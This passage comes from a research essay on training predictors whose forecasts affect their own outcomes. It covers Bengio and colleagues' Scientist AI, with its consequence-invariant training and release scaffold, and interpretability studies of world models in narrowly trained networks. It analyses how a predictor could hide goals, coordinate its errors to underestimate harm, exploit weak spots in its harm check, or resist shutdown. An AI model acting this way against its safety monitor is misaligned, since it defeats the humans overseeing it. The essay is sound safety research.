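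### Retraining on a model's own effects

Statisticians and machine learning researchers study forecasts that shift their own data under the name *performative prediction*. Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues and distinguish two solutions, which can be written with the distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ brings about:

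$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]\qquad\quad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces when deployed, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data it would produce. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that optimal models are usually harder to find, because finding them requires knowing how the population would respond to many undeployed models.

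Suppose the newspaper retrains its predictor every year on the previous year's outcomes. If the first forecast is below 0.5, about 10% of such banks suffer runs and the next forecast is 0.10. If the first forecast is 0.5 or more, the next one is 0.95. Either way, the forecast then stays the same every year. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that gradient updates on observed outcomes settle at a nearby fixed point if the world's reaction to the forecast is weak enough. Which fixed point that is depends on where training starts, and training never compares fixed points with one another. The Covid-19 example has no fixed point, so a predictor retrained on each wave would alternate between forecasting many cases and forecasting few.

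The bank task's original outcomes were the same whatever the predictor output, but retraining adds outcomes that depend partly on the forecasts printed from earlier versions. A new predictor can therefore reduce its loss by taking those forecasts into account. Suppose the archive eventually contains a hundred banks with identical accounts. The newspaper replaced its predictor partway through, so it printed 0.10 for half of them and 0.95 for the rest, and runs occurred at those rates. A new predictor that ignores the printed forecasts can do no better than predict 0.525 for every bank, with an average loss of 0.69. One that takes them into account can achieve an average loss of 0.26.

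Training now strongly rewards representing how printed forecasts affect depositors, so the data no longer fit both kinds of predictor equally well. This representation becomes an output-effect model if the new predictor only adds that the newspaper will print the new predictor's forecast too. Language models trained on accounts of earlier chatbots are in a similar position.

Even so, retraining doesn't directly reward choosing a forecast for its effects, because the outcomes in the archive have already happened when the new predictor is trained on them. Selecting between models can reward it. If the newspaper tries several predictors for a year each and keeps the one with the lowest loss on its own printed forecasts, it will keep one that outputs 0.95. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same risk when developers search for training settings by total score over a long period, and *Non-myopia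 stories* reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which such selection sometimes produced models that chose outputs for their effects. Consequence-invariant training, as Bengio and colleagues define it, rules out this kind of selection.

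## Training a predictor to forecast effects without being rewarded for them

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents. The design's main requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which the predictor would model the effects of its answers but get no reward for those effects. The paper argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, act only by giving probabilities, and have no goals.

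The 2025 plan relied partly on the system having no situational awareness (knowledge of its own place in the world) and no memory from one question to the next. Users could also ask about an imagined world in which its answer had no influence. In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues instead train the predictor to answer questions about the effects of its own released outputs, because the system's safety check depends on those forecasts.

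Cohen and Hutter argued that a predictor has no reason to learn that its computation affects the outside world. The new design removes this protection by teaching the predictor about those effects, so its safety depends on the predictor having no reason to use the knowledge.

### From sources to a released answer

People write to persuade, deceive and protect themselves, and a language model that learns to predict their words may pick up the same drives. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a program to label every source before training. It would record most texts as claims, with the author, place and date. Only direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, and proven statements would count as facts. For example, the data would truthfully record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is accelerating upwards, even though the claim is false.

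Whenever a record contains a claim, the predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim itself is true. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might account for the record, such as what the author believed. Users can then ask whether the Earth is flat, rather than what someone would write about it.

In fields such as psychology and history, nearly all the data would be claims, so the predictor might never learn what it means to state a fact there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the compulsory probability gives it practice in every field. They also expect facts to explain the data more compactly than separate explanations of what each person said, but treat this as an assumption that needs testing. They describe what the labelling program must do but give no algorithm for it.

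The predictor $Q$ should approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is what remains of a set of starting beliefs after someone updates them on all the evidence:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n)$$

Here $P_0$ is the starting belief, or prior, which favours theories with short descriptions, $D_n$ is the fixed set of $n$ labelled records, and $y$ is a statement to assess given $x$. The training objective $J(Q)$ must be zero when $Q$ matches the posterior on every permitted question, and positive otherwise, so fully minimising it would determine the predictor's answers to all those questions. The prover's loss $L(f)$ compared answers only on recorded pairs, so very different networks could have the same loss. But nobody can compute this posterior exactly, and the paper sets conditions for $J$ without giving a complete objective that meets them.

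A separate layer of ordinary code, the *scaffold*, decides what to release. It asks the predictor how likely some harmful event $H$ is if the system releases the answer $q$, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. The comparison uses log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\Delta=\mathrm{logit}\,Q\big(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(\text{release } q)\big)-\mathrm{logit}\,Q\big(H\mid c,\mathrm{do}(\text{withhold})\big)$$

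Here $c$ is the context, and $\mathrm{do}$ marks an action that somebody takes. The scaffold withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. If releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, $\Delta$ is about 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would allow it.

### What training may not use

The consequence-invariance requirement covers the objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing among *checkpoints* (copies of a network saved during training). None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers.

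Developers therefore can't choose a checkpoint by its error after deployment, because that could favour one that causes bank runs. They can choose checkpoints by how well they fit the fixed data. They can also add later outcomes to the data and train a new predictor on the larger dataset, provided those outcomes enter as ordinary records.

The ban prevents training from penalising the predictor for causing an effect that somebody dislikes. The predictor can still learn about consequences, because training can penalise it for forecasting an effect differently from the posterior.

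The rule would be hard to follow in practice. Read strictly, it would stop a company from withdrawing a predictor that caused harm and trying others until the complaints ended. The company would mean well, but this process would also favour predictors whose harm nobody noticed.

The paper also states the requirement mathematically. Let $\sigma$ be a way of exchanging possible futures that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if $J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$ and each update has the same probability for a predictor $Q$ as for its exchanged counterpart $\sigma Q$. An objective that favored one of two equally probable futures would violate this condition.

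In the paper's example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 that it will move right comes true once published. A predictor could therefore steer the marker towards 5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever it is below 5 and 0.25 whenever it is above. Swapping left and right is one of the permitted exchanges, so a predictor that is itself invariant must satisfy

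$$Q(\text{right}\mid z)=1-Q(\text{right}\mid -z)$$

where $z$ is the marker's position. The steering predictor forecasts 0.75 at both 3 and −3, so it violates this condition. But a predictor that steers the marker towards 0 forecasts 0.25 at 3 and 0.75 at −3, and it passes.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that invariance rules out steering towards an outcome only if that outcome has an equally probable mirror image. Many outcomes that people worry about, such as an AI system preventing its own shutdown, have no obvious mirror image. Invariance is also a requirement on the training process, not on every predictor produced during training, since a randomly initialised network would almost certainly violate it. Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders could hardly verify invariance from the system's behaviour.

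### One answer for each possible release

The $\mathrm{do}$ in the predictor's questions treats the released number as an intervention, something set from outside, so the number can change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past. A printing error in a newspaper has the same effect on readers who know about it. If a careful newspaper prints a 0.95 probability of a bank run, its readers may conclude that the bank's accounts already looked bad. If they learn that the number was a printing error, they can't infer anything about the accounts from it, although they may still expect a panic.

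Every question of this form has one correct answer, fixed by the prior and the data. In the bank example, the predictor would learn the whole function $f(p)$ without having to choose which of the two self-fulfilling forecasts to release. The design also prevents any learning signal from passing back through the released number to the predictor.

The choice among fixed points arises only in the scaffold, which looks for a number $q$ that stays correct after release:

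$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\mathrm{do}(\text{release } q)\big)$$

If several numbers satisfy the equation, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the number with the lowest predicted harm. If none do, it can release the number that comes closest.

The predictor needs data from which to learn these effects. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which a forecast changes its own outcome, then adding the results to the data. They also require that the causes that will operate in the future already operated in the past. This is reasonable for physics, but less so for public reactions to a forecaster more accurate than any before it, because such reactions have little precedent.

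### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

The predictor will make errors until training reaches the exact posterior, and the safety theorem concerns what those errors could do. The designers choose a harmful event $H$ and compare its log-odds when the predictor operates behind its safety check with its log-odds when the system never answers. A predictor is dangerous if the first exceeds the second by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$. Both probabilities come from the posterior, so the theorem does not protect against hazards that the data don't reveal.

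Because the safety check uses the predictor's own forecasts of harm, a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way. The theorem groups predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal training loss. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when networks have random starting weights, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most that training can multiply the fraction in any band. Then at every step $t$ of training,

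$$\Pr(\text{the predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof applies this limit to each band and averages over the bands. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion were dangerous at the start and training could multiply that fraction by at most a million, the probability that training produces a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

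To show how small the fraction could be, Bengio and colleagues describe a chatbot that gradually causes severe mental harm to 100 healthy users. Causing this harm might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, a fraction $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$ would make them all. They offer this as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

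An appendix to the paper gives a geometric version of the argument. If a predictor's errors spread evenly in all directions over a million questions, the 10,000 questions that matter for the harm account for 1% of the squared error on average. By the paper's formula, the probability that they account for 2% or more is below $10^{-849}$.

But a neural network's errors are not independent, because it computes all its answers with the same weights. If a network wrongly learned that flattery is harmless, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 bad judgments, and the fraction of such networks might be closer to 1% than to $10^{-20{,}000}$. According to the appendix, the estimate can break down if harmful errors line up with variations that hardly affect the loss.

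The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is reassuring only if nothing in training leads towards them. In a talk on the same programme, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. Accurate predictors do too, but training finds them because the loss favours accuracy. Researchers also could not measure the dangerous fraction in the low-loss bands by sampling random networks, because these almost never predict the world well. The theorem therefore leaves open much of the original question of which low-loss solutions training prefers.

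### Which assumptions do the work

The main theorem assumes that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, and its proof does not use consequence-invariance. Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small, because training has no direct signal that picks out dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can directly compute $C_{\text{bad}}$ or $R_{\text{shell}}$ in practice. Researchers could disprove an optimistic estimate by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not confirm it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note on an earlier harm bound from Bengio and collaborators, asks whether anyone can ensure that the condition of such a guarantee holds without assuming the conclusion, and the same question applies to $C_{\text{bad}}$.

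The full safety argument also assumes that the safety check would be adequate if the predictor matched the posterior exactly. But checking each answer separately can miss risk that builds up over many answers. Suppose each released answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a harm that starts at a probability of 0.1%, which is below the threshold in the earlier example. If the increases add up, 50 answers raise the probability to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a risk budget for the whole period of use, but leave the details to later work.

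With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and the system would then be as safe as its ideal version. This simpler argument does not need $C_{\text{bad}}$. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way, which are the only ones anyone will have.

The argument does not cover misuse, harm from errors caused by too little data or computation, or people choosing the prior or the data to steer the result. It also does not cover interactions between several predictors, which can bring back the choice between fixed points.

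Nobody had built the system as the paper describes it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said the plan was to build a rough early version. He added that the guarantees require training from scratch rather than adapting an existing language model. This is because an existing model's weights are not random, and it may already have acquired the tendencies that the theorem's argument assumes are rare.

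### Data full of people who choose by effects

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 plan, objects that a model needs human data to learn about the world, and that training on such data again produces a model that can play a malicious character. The labels partly answer this objection, because when a threatening letter is labeled as something a person wrote, the predictor's task is to explain the letter rather than write another one.

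To explain the letter well, however, the predictor would still have to represent plans, deception and the effects of words in detail. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good predictor could reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word probabilities if asked the right series of questions. The predictor could therefore still imitate human goals, though only when asked.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that the posterior would assign lower probability to theories with hidden agendas, because describing an agenda takes extra bits. But any good theory of human writing already has to describe agents with goals, and the 2026 design already trains the predictor to represent its own answers and their effects. A theory with a hidden agenda could reuse both, so it would need extra bits only to connect them and to specify a goal and a reason to act on it. This weakens the argument but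 leaves it some force.

The 2026 paper adds that if the evidence pointed to a malicious agent behind the data, an honest posterior would predict the harm that agent would cause, and the safety check would withhold more answers.

The remaining danger is that the network's internal planning could influence its answers, even though the posterior it is supposed to approximate has no such planning. The paper responds that biased answers raise the loss, which is true, but the increase could be tiny. If safety questions make up a hundredth of the training weight and the network biases one in a thousand of them, the bias affects only a hundred-thousandth of the total training weight.

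Withholding rewards for effects is therefore not enough to prevent dangerous predictors. It removes the most direct way for training to produce effect-sensitive choice, which is an advantage over training on people's reactions. But training a predictor to explain human behaviour favours planning machinery, which a dangerous predictor would also need to coordinate its errors. Dangerous predictors could then become more common as accuracy improves, even without any reward for effects, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be large. Whether that happens is an empirical question.

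Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally believes. The Explainer puts the predictor's reasons into sentences that people can check, and inconsistent reasons raise the loss. Beliefs that the network never states could escape this check.

### Choice returns in the release layer

The scaffold is designed to choose outputs for their effects. It withholds an answer because of the harm it might cause, and it may choose the less harmful of two self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the safety check is "a kind of agentic thing", but people write down its goal, so others can inspect and dispute it.

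Someone therefore has to decide what counts as harm and how much of it to accept. The safety check also treats withholding an answer as the cautious option, which would be wrong for a flood warning, for example. Heitzig notes that the problem of several self-fulfilling answers has moved from the predictor to the scaffold, where the rule for reporting a set of probabilities could resolve it. Heitzig also proposes giving the safety check a range of harm probabilities instead of one, so that it could release an answer, withhold it or refer it to a person.

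Even if the predictor has no goals, the scaffold can also turn it into an agent. The 2025 paper pointed out that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. The forum post adds that such a predictor's honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent.

Bengio now plans to build such an agent deliberately. The system would use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, then choose accordingly. But a search through many possible actions tends to find those whose harm the predictor underestimates. If one harmful action in 10,000 wrongly looks safe, a system that checks one harmful action will probably reject it, but a system that checks a million will find about 100 that pass.

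Bengio proposes using the same network for both judgments, having it estimate its own uncertainty, and training the agent not to exploit cases where the harm forecast is unreliable. This might work if the network's estimated uncertainty is high where its forecasts are wrong, but it would fail on wrong forecasts to which the network assigns low uncertainty. The published theorem covers only the predictor, so the agent needs a separate safety argument.

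## What networks trained on narrow tasks have been found to represent

Researchers can examine a trained network to see what it represents, but few well-known systems have been trained only on consequence-independent tasks. The general models behind the mathematical results of 2026 were first trained on a broad range of text, and so was DeepSeek-Prover, a model built for proofs.

Game-playing networks meet the condition better, as do small models trained from random weights on one kind of data to predict the next item in a sequence. They are also easier to study, because researchers know the true state of the game and can compare it with what the network computes.

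### A board that nobody described

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Earlier game programs, including AlphaZero, had the rules and board layout built in. Othello-GPT received only lists of symbols, each standing for one of the 60 playable squares, with no indication of which squares were neighbours. Its 20 million training games were made up of random legal moves, so the training did not reward good play.

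On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a copy without any game that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network's accuracy did not come simply from memorizing games.

Researchers used *probes* to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. A two-layer probe had an error rate of about 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

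A probe could be accurate because it works out the board itself from activations that only record the moves, or because the network represents the board without using it in its predictions. To test whether the network uses a board representation, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of mistakes, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, was 0.12, against 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could never arise in a legal game, so memorized patterns of play would have been little help. The average there was 0.06, against 2.59 without the edit.

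One result was puzzling. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, and not by colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for colour stayed at about 75%. Editing also became simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one vector to the activations at each layer:

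$$x' = x+\alpha\,v$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $v$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 mistakes, and erasing one left 0.02.

Much of an Othello board is easy to guess, however, so a high score can be misleading. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a baseline that records who played on each square but never flips a disc. That baseline is already about 81% accurate. Garg's measure is the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes:

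$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

The probes close 92% of the gap for "mine", "yours" and "empty". For colours, a nonlinear probe closes 45%, and a linear one does worse than the baseline. The main claim about the board still holds after this check, but the earlier claim about colours looks much weaker.

Later work has mostly extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules as well as the board. Their linear probes separated legal moves from illegal ones and distinguished three kinds of illegal move (onto an occupied square, trapping nothing, and out of turn). A simpler detector that measures only how far the activations shift from one move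 to the next scored an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues made no causal edits, so their results don't show that the network uses these distinctions.

### Many small rules

Othello-GPT may not compute its internal board the way a person would. A person replays the game move by move, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), previous research describes a procedure in which the network updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Cao and colleagues describe neurons that each respond to a particular pattern of trapped discs, and some researchers think the whole computation is a collection of such rules.

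The network does not always need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game there are few empty squares, and most of them are likely to be legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the represented board in 1,000 late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 mistakes. The network apparently uses both its representation of the board and a more direct method, so it should not be classified as only a direct mapping or only a world model.

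The task also affects which parts of the board the network represents well. Rofin and colleagues found that probes recover a square more accurately when it affects the next legal moves, and that the difference grows in deeper layers. Li and colleagues used their edits to measure which squares influenced each prediction. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares also influenced the predictions, which makes sense because strong players consider the whole board.

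### Good directions from a bad map

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

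"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed stricter tests and applied them to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks were trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and some on random walks. The tests compare pairs of partial routes. If both routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after each. If the intersections or destinations differ, it should recognize continuations that are valid for only one of the routes.

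| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

By the first two measures, all three networks seem to have learned the city's layout. But the map reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes included streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. The networks trained on shortest routes failed almost completely when a tenth of their turns were replaced with random legal ones. Even the probes were misleading here, because a probe can read the current location from a network that doesn't use that information consistently.

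Variety in the training data seems to matter more than quantity. The random-walk network did train on the most routes, 91 million. But the network with altered street lengths trained on 31 million and did no better overall than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. The Othello results were similar. The network trained on random games passed the strict tests and kept playing legally after detours, while the one trained on championship games failed at both. The Othello comparison is weaker evidence, because the championship network had only about 112,000 games to train on.

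Networks tend to settle on simple rules that lower the loss, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*, and the route planners' rules were shortcuts. The word "shortcut" can also mean a method that skips steps but still gives the correct answer. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, such as a lamp that switches on or off each time someone presses a button. To find out whether the lamp is on after 1,000 presses, it is enough to check whether the count is odd or even. Vafa and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who proved that transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton and showed that transformers can learn to do so when trained on the correct states. Liu and colleagues call these shallow solutions shortcuts.

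A network can therefore skip steps and still track the world accurately. The route planners instead learned rules that worked on routes like those in training but failed on others. The prover in the dispute might fail in the same way if its training theorems all favoured one accidental habit.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law behind them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets circling stars under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

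Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network already computed something like this force, it should need only a few examples to learn to report it. The researchers trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces badly.

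They then trained it to report the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems and used symbolic regression to search for the formula that best fit its answers. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. The same search found the correct law from the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

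The comparison model had an advantage, however. A small planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the transformer's training data contained almost no evidence about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces in the solar system test so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass, and in the later tests they included two labelled points from each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, where both masses should affect the motion, and obtained $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong. Unobservable mass therefore probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

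Predicting an orbit does not require a concept of force. Kepler used ellipses to predict planetary positions very accurately before Newton explained why the ellipses occur. The transformer may have learned something closer to Kepler's geometry, or a patchwork of local rules, and either would have the same loss as Newtonian mechanics. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a world model only needs to capture the aspects of its environment that are useful for its purpose. By that standard, the network has a world model of positions but not of forces.

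In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues re-examined Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 labelled examples at a time, and checked whether the networks generalized the labels according to the board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 at treating identical boards alike, no better than the 0.71 of one that started from random weights. It scored worse at telling different boards apart, 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to group boards with the same legal next moves.

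This is compatible with the causal edits because the experiments measure different things. The edits show that a board representation controls the prediction of legal moves, but a network does not necessarily build on the full board when it learns something else, as the labels show. If a prover trained only on proofs behaved in the same way, it would keep the distinctions that matter for the next valid step and represent the others less clearly.

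### Looking ahead in chess

Othello-GPT's training didn't require it to consider future moves, because its training games were random. A chess network has to pick good moves, which depend on what can follow them. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. It used tactical puzzles with one best line of play, which are hard to solve without considering later moves.

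"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests whether a chess network uses future moves. It uses activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different run and measures how the output changes. The activations on the square where a piece would land two turns later were unusually important. Some of the network's attention heads, which move information between squares, passed information from that later square back to the square of the immediate move. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

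*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also considers more than one line of play, though how it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

These results count against the strongest version of the direct-mapping claim, that training on a consequence-independent task produces a system that does not model the future at all. They leave open the narrower claim that such a system does not model effects outside its task, since the moves the network forecasts are all within the game.

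Look-ahead also does not always determine the choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain moves, override the look-ahead. So even in a game, a network can represent the consequences of a move and still choose another. A prover that represented its readers' reactions could ignore them in the same way.

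### Preparing for later words

Researchers can test how much a language model's computation at one token serves later tokens by blocking the training signal that reaches that token from later predictions. Wu and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 and called it *myopic training*.

Rofin and colleagues used this method on tiny transformers trained on simple children's stories. The myopic networks had an average loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. If these losses are in nats, the usual unit, the myopic networks gave the correct next token less than half as much probability, on a geometric average. Probes for parts of speech and other grammatical features worked about equally well on both kinds of network. So preparing for later tokens seems to help with something other than simple grammar, perhaps following the story as a whole.

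Preparation of this kind is not the same as planning. Rofin and colleagues trained a simple linear map in Gemma 2, a Google language model, to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one. If the network were planning ahead, the map should rely on the features that mainly serve later predictions, but those features contributed less to the map than the others did. A feature of the current word, such as its topic, often helps predict later words too, so a network can appear to look ahead without preparing anything for that purpose.

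Rhyming verse provides a clearer case. Anthropic reported in 2025 that one of its language models plans its rhymes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), features for possible rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before the model writes the second. The model then chooses the words of the second line partly to reach the planned ending, which goes beyond general preparation.

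A poet picks a rhyme partly to please a reader, but the model does not need to represent that motive. It can learn from the rhymes in finished poems that the second line has to end on a suitable word. The consequence it plans for is how its own line ends. The model was also trained on broad text and then as an assistant, so the experiment does not show whether the planning came from predicting fixed text alone.

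### Looking for effects outside the task

The variables in all these experiments are part of the task itself: the discs on a board, a taxi's position, a planet's motion, a chess move two turns away, or the last word of a line. None of the experiments tested whether a narrowly trained network represents how its outputs affect anyone outside the task.

People have sometimes drawn broader conclusions from these experiments. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who cited the Othello work to support the view that language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. The paper argues that the evidence supports such a claim within the domain the experiments specify. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board shows that a network can infer hidden states from a list of moves, which makes it more plausible that a theorem prover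 could infer something about where its theorems come from. It does not show that the prover would connect that information to the effects of its proofs.

If researchers searched Othello-GPT for a representation of the people who read its predictions and found none, they would learn very little. Its training data contained nothing about readers, and no theory in the dispute predicts that it would represent them. The same search would be much more informative in a prover that began as a language model.

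Linear probes of Othello-GPT failed at first because they looked for the colour of a disc, when the network represented whether the disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. Researchers looking for a representation of a mathematician's likely reaction would also have to guess which variable the network uses, and a failed probe might only mean that they guessed badly. A successful probe could also mislead them, because long proofs probably annoy referees more than short ones, and the probe could predict annoyance from length alone. Garg's method would address this by first measuring how well the text of the proof predicts the reaction without the network.

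Even if a probe found a forecast of the reader's reaction beyond that baseline, the forecast could describe how readers respond to proofs in general, not to the proof the network is writing. Researchers could edit the forecast, as Li and colleagues edited the board, and see whether the prover then writes a different valid proof. They could also compare the model before and after its training on proofs. If the forecast faded, that would support the argument that training removes what the task does not need. If it remained but editing it never changed a proof, the prover would still represent readers' reactions but not use them to choose its proofs.

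## How to test whether a model's answers depend on their effects

Researchers can look for effect-sensitive choice without opening up a network. They keep a question and its correct answer fixed, change only what the answer will cause, and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has to decide whether a student's proof is valid, and the proof contains a mistake. In one condition, the model reads that the answer "invalid" will cost the student a scholarship. In the other, it reads that the answer "valid" will. The proof is invalid either way. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ is the correct answer, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two accounts of what the answers will cause, the test measures

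$$\Delta=P(y^*\mid x,c_1)-P(y^*\mid x,c_2)$$

For a consequence-blind model, $\Delta$ is zero.

The design follows from the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which roughly counts a system as an agent if it would choose differently when its choices had different results. In the paper's example, a mouse in the middle of three squares can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse finds out, the mouse will start going left. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

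If a system can't find out that the consequences of its answers have changed, we can't conclude anything from its answers staying the same. If a thermostat's heater starts cooling the room, the thermostat will go on as before, although its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone, and they say the same of most policies that reinforcement learning produces. A language model can learn about new consequences from its prompt, even though its weights are frozen. A prover that reads only theorems cannot, so researchers would have to supply the information during training.

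### Ties between correct answers

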